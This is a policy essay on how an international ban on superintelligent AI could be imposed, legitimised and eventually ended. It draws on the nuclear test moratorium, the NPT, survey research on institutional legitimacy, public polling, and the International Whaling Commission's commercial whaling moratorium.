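A closer comparison is the pause in nuclear testing that began in late 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each announced its own halt and stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause held for almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests, after a couple of days' notice. It had evidently been preparing them for some time. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, and it has lasted.

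Rivals can therefore improvise a halt, and it can hold for a few years. But a country that secretly prepared to resume AI training could gain more than the Soviet Union gained from its tests. It could keep its chips ready and its researchers employed, then start a large training run on the day it withdrew.

An improvised halt is worse than a standing institution mainly when it has to last for months. In the first hours, the engineers in the building are better placed than any treaty body to stop a dangerous run. After a few weeks, the run has stopped and the remaining questions are about evidence, fairness and other countries' conduct, which a standing institution handles much better.

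### Turning an emergency order into an institution

Emergency arrangements often become permanent. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* describes how states first used groups such as the G7 and G20 to manage crises, then for continuing work on many subjects. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to stop drug money from being laundered. The task force worked on temporary mandates for 30 years, until its members' ministers gave it an open-ended one in 2019. Countries that never joined still follow its rules, because banks avoid countries on its blacklist.

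OpenAI is trying something similar on a small scale. During its September pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November it began placing outside assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. OpenAI has also promised to argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Such rules would make the next pause easier to check, though OpenAI could still withdraw them.

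An arrangement can also become permanent without a mandate. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the NSA is considering tighter restrictions on AI companies. If the agency keeps adding informal requests for several years, it will become an AI regulator that Congress never voted for.

Berg's letter did better because it included a plan for its own replacement. It asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and it called for the international meeting that became Asilomar. The Proliferation Security Initiative had no such plan. In 2009 President Obama said he wanted to turn it into a durable international institution, but it still has no treaty or secretariat.

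Governments could write a plan of this kind for AI before they agree on a ban. For example, a short protocol could let any two member governments from different alliances order a suspect training run to stop for 14 days. The order must name the laboratory and give reasons, and an official registry keeps a copy. The laboratory must preserve its logs and the partly trained model. Within the 14 days, the laboratory presents its side to a panel of judges and engineers from a list that all members approved in advance. The order lapses after 14 days unless a larger council votes to extend it. The two governments that issued the order can't take part in that vote.

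A laboratory should also be able to claim compensation if the panel finds that the order was a mistake. At $2 an hour for each chip, a fairly typical rental price, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for 14 days would cost about $6.7 million. A modest fund could pay for several such mistakes a year, which would make it easier for officials to order a halt early and to admit when they were wrong.

The members would have to settle three harder points beforehand: whether the protocol covers military laboratories, what happens if the host government refuses to pass on the order, and which body takes over if a halt lasts longer than a few months. Without a named successor, the two governments that gave the first order would probably go on running the halt themselves.

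## Whether legitimacy keeps a ban in force

If two governments kept an emergency halt running for years, they would need other countries to keep obeying them. Some of those countries would stop worrying about superintelligence, and others would find ways to profit from breaking the rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, even though many of its members consider it unfair. This suggests that a treaty can last without the legitimacy that supporters of a broad treaty often expect to keep such countries compliant.

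### Why states obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gives three reasons why a state might follow a rule. It may fear punishment, it may think the rule serves its interests, or it may believe that it ought to obey. Hurd calls this belief legitimacy, and makes no claim about whether the rule is just.

Suppose Brazil keeps its laboratories below a training limit. If it does so only out of fear, inspectors must watch the laboratories constantly, and every new threat makes Brazilians more resentful. If it does so out of self-interest, it will reconsider whether the ban benefits it after each election or new algorithm, and leave once it doesn't. If Brazilian officials think the limit is rightful, they mostly stop reconsidering, and anyone who wants to break the limit has to explain why. Hurd thinks legitimacy takes more effort to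 establish than coercion but less to maintain.

The difference matters most when enforcement gets weaker. Suppose a government values a secret AI project at $100 billion, expects sanctions to cost it $300 billion, and sees a 40% chance that inspectors will catch it. The expected penalty is $120 billion, so it obeys. If chips become easier to hide and the chance falls to 25%, the expected penalty drops to $75 billion. The government will now cheat unless it would give up more than $25 billion to avoid breaking a rule it respects. Hurd would object to putting a dollar value on that respect, because he thinks accepting a rule changes what a government sees as its interests. But a government that valued superintelligence at $10 trillion would need an extraordinary respect for rules to obey.

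A ban might not need much legitimacy if every government thought it was plainly in its own interest. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher, doubts they would. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that a pause asks each country to give up an advantage while trusting that its rivals are doing the same. He prefers restraints that help a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force, because machines that can escalate a battle on their own endanger the army that uses them.

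Amir's objection has little force for a government that already sees superintelligence as a threat to itself. Legitimacy matters most for governments that are unsure of the threat, or whose predecessors signed the ban when people were more frightened.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that reputation would be the main thing keeping the great powers to an agreement, unless each could switch off the other's AI hardware. But reputation matters mainly to countries that need to keep trading, and Finke isn't sure that a country with advanced AI would still need to trade with countries that lacked it.

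### The nuclear bargain and the resentment it causes

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 190 or 191 parties, depending on whether one counts North Korea.

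The other members have complained about the disarmament promise for half a century. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five states still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more. In 1995 members made the treaty permanent, as part of a package that included a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. No such zone exists, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed statement. Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in 2013 in protest over the missing zone, but Egypt has stayed in the treaty.

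North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, gave notice in 1993 after a dispute over inspections, and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it needed to wait only one more day, because it had already served the rest of the three months' notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has had no visible effect on North Korea's arsenal.

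No other member has followed North Korea out of the NPT. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but nine have them today. The NPT isn't the only reason, since most countries never had much use for a bomb. Still, North Korea's exit didn't start a rush for the bomb in East Asia, as it could have.

### What held the other members

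Some members stayed because a stronger country pushed them. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States threatened to reconsider its military support. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon afterwards gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium. In late 2021, a poll for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. The government has stayed in the treaty anyway, presumably because it values the American alliance and fears sanctions.

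South Africa had more to gain by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than by staying out. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and joined the treaty in 1991, when it wanted to trade normally with the rest of the world.

Ukraine is a better case for legitimacy. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again on a much larger scale in 2022. Few countries have had a better excuse to leave the treaty, but Ukraine stayed in. However, it depended on Western weapons and money, which it might have lost by trying to build a bomb, so self-interest could also explain why it stayed.

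Hurd warns that a high rate of compliance doesn't show why a rule is followed, since all three motives produce the same behaviour. He suggests looking at the excuses rule-breakers make and at whether powerful outsiders defend the rule, though he thinks neither test is conclusive.

The NPT does fairly well on both. North Korea claimed to have used the treaty's own withdrawal clause and counted the days of notice, which it is unlikely to have done if nobody cared about the rules. After its 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council, including China and Russia, voted unanimously for sanctions. But North Korea may have cited the clause only for show, and China had its own reasons not to want a nuclear-armed neighbour.

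Most likely, all three motives helped, and legitimacy mattered least for the states most tempted to get nuclear weapons. The NPT has also kept nearly all its members for decades even though it is unequal, which is encouraging for MIRI's two-government agreement.

An AI ban would lack some of the NPT's advantages. South Korea can do without nuclear weapons partly because its ally has them. Under a working AI ban, no country would have a superintelligence to protect its allies, although nobody would need protection from one either. Giving up nuclear weapons also costs a country very little economic growth. Finke points out that limits on AI would combine a danger like that of nuclear war with economic sacrifices like those of environmental treaties. A government that is content without nuclear weapons might well still want better AI for its economy.

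Finke also argues that governments accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger. They had seen Hiroshima, whereas a successful ban would prevent any comparable demonstration of what superintelligence can do.

### A standard for the right to rule

A treaty can stay in force even if it doesn't deserve to. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) provides a test of normative legitimacy that many scholars use. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make a global body legitimate, since many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. They also think it unrealistic to demand worldwide democracy. Instead, they propose several criteria. An institution's claim to rule is stronger if it meets more of them, but one that fails a criterion may still be legitimate.

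One part of legitimacy is the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. Buchanan and Keohane treat this as normally necessary but never sufficient, partly because weak countries often can't refuse. A small democracy, for example, would lose too much by staying out of the World Trade Organization for its membership to count as a free choice. Brazil's consent to a ban run by Washington and Beijing would have the same defect, since it could expect to lose its supply of AI chips if it refused. A broad treaty body might well threaten the same embargo, so Brazil's consent to that body would be only somewhat freer, although Brazil could vote on the rules later. Either body could improve on this by asking members to reaffirm the treaty every few years, which Buchanan and Keohane suggest as one way to test consent, at the risk that some would decline.

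Under *minimal moral acceptability*, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights. These include physical security, freedom from slavery and forced occupations, and subsistence. A ban on publishing AI research would violate none of these. Military strikes on data centres could violate the right to physical security, because they could kill technicians and guards. Buchanan and Keohane also think that where police and courts exist, physical security requires due process. A researcher who faces prison for a forbidden experiment should therefore get a fair hearing. Broad membership wouldn't guarantee this, so a body with a hundred members would need to write the right to a fair hearing into its treaty, just as two governments would.

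An institution passes the *comparative benefit* test if it provides something people couldn't otherwise get and no feasible alternative would do much better. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes and the only alternative is an unrestricted race, a ban run by two governments passes easily. It would stop passing once a body with broad membership could do the job significantly better without a disruptive transition. A broad body that spent ten years negotiating while companies kept training larger models would fail the test from the start.

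*Institutional integrity* means that an institution roughly follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with powerful allies in the 1990s. A two-government ban would be very vulnerable to this failure, because either government could favour its own companies and then veto any finding against itself.

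Bodies with broad membership fail this test too. In the 1990s the United Nations let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. More than half the companies in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates, and the officials who should have caught this didn't follow the UN's own rules.

### Accountability and secrecy

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these tests, so Buchanan and Keohane add a requirement for accountability and transparency. Accountability needs a standard, information about whether officials met it, and someone who can penalize them if they didn't. The right people also have to hold the officials to account. The World Bank, for instance, has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, which does little for the poor countries its decisions affect. MIRI's technical body would be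 extremely accountable, but only to the US and Chinese governments. A body with broader membership would answer to more governments, but an Indian company would still depend on India's government to speak for it.

Buchanan and Keohane want campaigners, scientists and legislators to have enough information to challenge the institution's goals as well as its conduct. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic inspect the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume the worst.

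An AI ban would be hard to scrutinise, because a full account of why officials prohibited a training method might teach readers how to use it. Both types of body could still publish their training limits and a reason for each refusal, with the technical details removed. Outsiders could combine these with satellite images of data centres and records of chip sales. Buchanan and Keohane think officials behave better when they can't predict which scattered facts a critic will put together. They accept that secrecy is sometimes right, but would require officials to justify it.

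By this standard, a broad treaty body has a better claim to legitimacy than a two-government ban, mainly because of consent and integrity. But Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution can be legitimate despite serious faults if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be grim, and it is able and willing to improve. A two-government ban could make this case in an emergency. The case would be much more convincing if the agreement named a date by which other countries would get votes.

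They also argue that support based on moral reasons is likely to be steadier than support based on interest or fear, because interests change and threats become less effective. This is plausible, but they give only reasoning for it, not data.

### What makes people trust an international body

The best measurements concern ordinary citizens. For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents first read one favourable sentence about the UN or the IMF, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

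| What the sentence was about | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant and reasonably large for one sentence. The largest was about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group. In real life people hear such claims repeatedly, and they react more strongly to bad news than to good, so the true effects may be larger.

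An equal say had the smallest effect, about half that of the largest. This weakens the main argument for a broad treaty body, which is that every country would have a voice. On the UN's work on military conflicts, only openness and the effect on democracy made a significant difference. On climate change, nothing did, perhaps because people already approved of the goal. If these results carry over to AI, a ban run by two governments that published their decisions might win more public confidence than one run by a hundred-member body that met in secret.

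Some evidence points the other way. Dellmuth and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Tana Johnson, which found that organisations lose public esteem when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. They also suggest that people may judge a body on more grounds when it has more power. Five of the six sentences mattered for the IMF, which can impose harsh conditions on borrowers. A body that could close laboratories anywhere in the world would have at least as much power as the IMF.

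Later work supports the emphasis on conduct. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) tested such messages for seven international bodies in the same four countries. A related chapter, *Communication about authority and purpose*, reports that information about how a body works and what it achieves changes opinions more than information about its powers and aims. Showing that a ban's inspectors are quick and competent would therefore probably improve their reputation more than reminding people that the ban is meant to save humanity.

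Public opinion of an international organisation also depends on who is praising or criticising it. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) reports a study in which almost 10,000 people in three countries read messages about five organisations. Messages from national governments and campaign groups influenced opinion more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. A president who wanted to leave an AI ban could therefore badly damage its reputation first, and the director of the body running it would struggle to counter the criticism.

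### From trust to obedience

None of these experiments tested whether a government obeyed a rule. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) comes closest. It surveyed 978 officials at 35 international bodies, each of whom read a description of an imaginary organisation and judged whether its members would follow its rules. The researchers varied four features at random and put the answers on a scale from −2 to 2.

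Expected compliance was 0.145 higher when all members could take part in decisions than when a few powerful states dominated the organisation. It was 0.170 higher when the organisation could impose economic sanctions than when it could only name and shame offenders. The two effects are too close to rank. Inspections and outside experts made no significant difference. Inspections could still matter, because sanctions are of little use unless somebody first finds the offender.

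These effects are modest on a scale four points wide. They also reflect what officials expect, and only 8.4% of those invited took part. International civil servants may like to think that fair procedures work. Still, Tokhi and colleagues offer some reason to believe that fairness helps even when sanctions are available, and that a ban's designers shouldn't rely on either alone.

### What happens after a loss of legitimacy

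*Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, 2022) found that international organisations became stronger after a legitimacy crisis "more often than not", whereas we would expect them to decline if legitimacy were essential. The book examined crises in 32 organisations between 1985 and 2020 and compared how each organisation's resources, formal powers and decision-making changed afterwards. It also included detailed studies of the World Trade Organization and the UN's climate convention.

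This is surprising, but there are possible explanations. Protests can frighten members into reforming an organisation or giving it more money, and governments tend to have crises over organisations that matter to them. But a larger budget doesn't mean members obey more. The sample also consists of organisations important enough to study, most of which could lose an argument, or even a member, and recover.

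An AI ban might not survive the loss of a major member as the Paris climate agreement did. Nearly 200 other parties stayed in that agreement after President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. If the United States left a ban on superintelligence and began a large training run, other countries' continued compliance would do little to reduce the danger. Public opinion also didn't prevent the American exit from the Paris agreement. In a Washington Post and ABC News poll in June 2017, 59% of Americans opposed leaving and only 28% supported it.

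Legitimacy is therefore more useful for keeping a hundred middling countries in a ban than for keeping in the two that matter most. It can still help with those two, because a president who leaves a respected treaty may lose votes, allies or the cooperation of officials. If the decision is close, that risk may be enough to prevent withdrawal.

### Public support for a ban

Polls in Britain and the United States suggest that a ban would start with considerable support. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

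Both sponsors campaign for a ban, and their questions were easy to agree with. The American figure combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe. The second group might include many AI company executives, who would say they intend to make it safe.

Small changes in a question also change the answers. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some AI development, using several wordings, and found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 Americans a similar question at about the same time and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed. Supporters still clearly outnumbered opponents, but a campaigner could describe support as a landslide or as barely half, depending on the poll.

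These questions also left out most of what would make a real ban unpopular, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centres, higher prices for computers, or a halt that lasted 20 years. Finke points out that most countries have little polling on the subject. That is a serious gap for a global ban, because opinion in Britain and the United States is a very poor guide to what people in China, India or Indonesia would accept.

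### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The broadest evidence on trust comes from a survey of 25 countries that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025. In the median country, 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. MIRI would put the two less trusted governments in charge and give the EU no vote. Pew asked about regulating AI in general, and people may have been expressing their feelings about each power as a whole, but those feelings would affect a ban too.

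People had slightly more faith in their own governments, with a median of 55% and a range from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. This suggests that voters would accept a ban more readily if national officials enforced it at home, even if an international body set the limits. It also suggests that India's public would strongly back its government in a dispute with American inspectors. Pew didn't survey China, so the poll can't show whether Chinese people would accept a ban that gave Washington half the votes.

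Americans were divided, with 44% trusting their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% not trusting it. In an earlier Pew survey, from August 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to do this. The wording differed slightly and the presidency changed hands between the surveys, so it's hard to say how much opinion moved.

Support for a ban doesn't show trust in the people who would run it. If 64% of Americans want a ban or a conditional halt and 44% trust their government to regulate AI, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 8% to 44%. Even the highest figure is less than half the country, and it doesn't account for what Americans think of China.

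For a companion volume to Sommerer and colleagues' book, Dellmuth, Tallberg and two co-authors surveyed citizens and elites, and found that elites consistently had more confidence in international organisations. Diplomats could therefore easily design a ban that seemed legitimate to other diplomats, then find that voters at home wanted the ban but not the inspectors.

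## Who decides when a ban ends

Voters who accept inspections will still want to know when they will end. Sceptics such as Barnett expect officials to keep extending a pause because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. Supporters of a ban fear instead that a government that wants faster growth, or thinks its own laboratories are ahead, will announce too early that scientists have solved the safety problem. Both groups distrust the officials who would decide, and a rule that protects against one error usually makes the other more likely.

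### The conditions on offer

The best-known condition for lifting a ban comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). This wording sets minimum requirements, so governments could lift the ban once both were met but wouldn't have to.

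Even people who signed the Statement read the safety condition differently. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz recounts an argument started by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence for ever. He objected to waiting "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz also signed, but he doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a very low risk.

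Someone would also have to set numerical thresholds for "broad" and "strong". Suppose 85% of American safety researchers approve of a design but only half of Chinese researchers do, and 70% of Americans want it built but only 45% of Indians do. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether that is enough.

Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list of conditions. They would wait until alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving problems over several years, and until there is an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add tests for unemployment or the concentration of power.

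But this list is in their explanation of the agreement, and the articles on amendment and duration don't mention it. The ban has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep it in force even after scientists had met every condition on the list. The two countries could also agree to lift it without any progress in alignment.

The final decision would probably fall to ministers, few of whom could follow a technical argument that a system is safe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. Tests of these abilities would at least expose a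 minister who was only repeating a briefing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

### Finke's survey of earlier treaties

Finke looked for precedents in nine agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None sets out a test for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly have rules for countries that want to leave early, and these vary a lot. No country could leave the Paris agreement in its first three years. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a country that gives notice during a war remains bound until the war is over.

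Finke assumes that an AI agreement would cap the computation used in training, and that governments would raise the cap in steps. Each step would need its own condition, which Finke judges by four tests. In order of importance, these are accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition is one that governments can meet only if the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its letter and other groups try to keep the ban. A condition preserves sovereignty if a country that changes its view of the risk has a way out other than cheating. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether governments have met it. Governments will also trust a condition more if it has a successful precedent.

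| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
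| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The rating for incidents seems too favorable. Finke accepts that a period without incidents under the restrictions would give little evidence of what might happen without them, and that someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

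Progress in safety and readiness scores highest on accuracy, but it is hard to measure. In one trial Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A panel that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limits too soon.

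### Five years, then new conditions

Finke recommends imposing the limits first and deciding later what would end them, because nobody can yet write good conditions. The model is the international response to ozone depletion. In 1985 governments signed a convention that mostly committed them to research, and two years later they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would have to reverse that order and start with restrictions, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did.

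During the first phase, which would last five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The member governments would have to accept the conditions, so the organisation couldn't impose any that they thought too lax or too strict. If the governments couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

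This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it favors any government that wants the ban to end. That government could reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group of members whose approval would be enough, though negotiators would then have to agree on who was in it.

Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. For example, an outsider that had been far behind might buy enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. Members would want to be able to resume their own work before the outsider was ready. The fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre is 12 months, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI,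 Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause at all.

A short notice period would also help a member that simply wanted to win. With 100,000 H100s at 40% of capacity, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Its rivals would have about five months from the day it gave notice to change its mind or restart their own projects. The MIRI agreement's stricter exit rules protect better against a member that wants to race, but they require a year's notice, which keeps honest members bound for longer if an outsider catches up.

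### How the default decides who has power

Suppose the United States and China have both obeyed a ban for ten years and sincerely disagree about whether to end it. China's advisers now believe that developers could build superintelligence safely, while American advisers want at least five more years of research.

Suppose the United States wants to keep the ban and China wants to end it. If lifting the ban requires both governments to agree, it continues, because the United States can refuse. If the ban expires after ten years unless both agree to renew it, it ends, because China can refuse. The evidence and the votes are the same in both cases, so the default alone determines which government gets its way. People who fear a permanent ban should therefore push for an expiry date, and those who fear a premature release should push for unlimited duration. The choice of default may matter more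 than the wording of the scientific test.

If a treaty doesn't say how it can end, international treaty law generally requires every party's consent to end it. The law also bars a party from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

The default matters even more when there are more members. If each member independently has a 5% chance of refusing, two members will fail to agree about 10% of the time, 20 members 64% of the time and 100 members more than 99% of the time. With 100 members, a ban that continues until everyone agrees to lift it would almost certainly stay in place, while a ban that expires unless everyone agrees to renew it would almost certainly end at the first deadline.

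If China can withdraw without much penalty, an American veto on lifting the ban delays China only for the notice period. The veto is more effective if a country that leaves must give up chips or face sanctions, but those penalties would deter Brazil much more than China. If an American government expected China to leave, it might do better to offer a higher training limit, with inspectors still in place, than to insist on the old limit and end up with neither a limit nor inspectors in China.

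With a renewal rule, China can wait for the deadline instead of withdrawing, and can demand something unrelated, such as lower tariffs, in return for its signature. The Washington Naval Treaty gave each member even more power, because after a minimum period one country's notice would end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on warships lapsed two years later.

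### The commercial whaling moratorium

A temporary ban can continue by default, as it has at the International Whaling Commission. Governments set up the commission under a 1946 treaty to conserve whales and so allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". In the 1960s whalers were still killing nearly 70,000 whales a year. Changing the catch limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018).

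Opponents of whaling got their majority partly by recruiting new members. The Commission grew from 17 countries to almost 40 between 1978 and 1982, its outgoing secretary told The Christian Science Monitor (*Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*, 2000). The new members included landlocked Switzerland. In 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The proposal would have failed if two of the 25 had voted against it.

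The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". It also provided for a review by 1990, based on the best scientific advice, at which members would consider other limits. But the review could not end the ban by itself, because any new limit would need three-quarters of the votes. Just over a quarter of the voting members could therefore keep the limit at zero indefinitely.

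Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections, which exempted them. Japan dropped its objection after the United States threatened to close American fishing grounds to it, according to Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*. It then killed 17,637 whales between 1987 and 2019 under a clause that allows whaling for research.

### A formula that nobody used

The International Whaling Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a formula for safe catches, according to the Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. The formula uses only past catches and survey estimates of current whale numbers. It sets the catch at zero if a population has fallen below 54% of its original size. The scientists unanimously recommended the formula, but the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest.

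Members accepted the formula the following year, but the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) said they shouldn't use it until they had also agreed on a full management scheme, including inspections. This was reasonable, since Soviet whalers had killed well over 100,000 more whales than they reported. Negotiators then argued for 12 years about observers on boats, DNA records of whale meat and who would pay.

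Some governments opposed any link between finishing the inspection scheme and lifting the moratorium. They could therefore vote against the scheme, and without it the moratorium stayed in force. In 2005 a Japanese plan to adopt a scheme and lift the moratorium lost by 29 votes to 23. A year later the talks were at an impasse.

An AI ban could easily get stuck in the same way. One of MIRI's suggested conditions is a globally monitored development project, which the United States and China would have to set up together. If either wanted the ban to continue, it could refuse to join, and the condition would remain unmet however much progress scientists made. Expert advice doesn't help to end a ban if the people who dislike the advice can block the next step.

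### Recruitment on the other side

Japan also recruited allies, and critics accused it of using aid to win the votes of poor countries. Transparency International's *Vote trading threatens the integrity of the International Whaling Commission* (2006) called for an investigation. That June, members declared the moratorium "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32, according to *Another close call whaling moratorium*. The moratorium stayed in force because lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

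In 2010 a London newspaper secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating for bribes. The reporters had posed as agents of a billionaire who wanted votes against whaling, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). That year the International Whaling Commission (2010) considered a compromise that would have set a ten-year interim period for settling the main disputes. Japan had agreed to cut its yearly Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but said the talks stalled largely because other countries wanted a date for ending the hunt altogether.

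### Changing aims and Japan's exit

In September 2018 Japan proposed setting catch limits for healthy whale populations and letting a simple majority approve future changes. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Liberia's delegate complained that members were clinging to a halt that was supposed to be temporary. New Zealand's delegate replied that the Commission had already set catch limits of zero. Japan announced in December that it was leaving, as Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018) reported, and left in 2019. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

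The reasons for the moratorium have also multiplied since 1982. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on Responsibilities Related to Commercial Whaling Activities* (2024), members supported keeping it so that whale populations could recover fully, but also to protect marine ecosystems and as a precaution against threats such as climate change and pollution. Counting whales can't show whether the last two aims have been met. A country that joined to manage a whaling industry could fairly feel that the others had changed the terms, although members are entitled to change their minds, and many people now think that killing whales is wrong however many there are. An AI ban that began because of extinction risk could similarly continue because of unemployment, which is already on MIRI's list as a possible test.

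The refusal to compromise also harmed whales. The same resolution notes that the remaining whaling countries calculate their own catch limits with less cautious versions of the formula than the one the Commission accepted. If the Commission had used its own formula, Japan might have stayed and hunted under stricter limits.

Even so, the moratorium has saved a great many whales. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024. That is roughly 1,150 a year, less than 2% of the yearly catch in the 1960s.

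### Where the comparison fails

A ban on superintelligence wouldn't work with exceptions on that scale. If a major power threatened to leave, members who wanted to keep the ban would therefore have a much stronger reason to compromise than the opponents of whaling had.

The scientific question is also harder for AI. Whale experts could count the animals and test their formula in simulations, so it is fair to criticise the Commission for ignoring a good answer. AI researchers have no comparable formula, and if they still had none after 40 years, keeping the ban might be the right decision.

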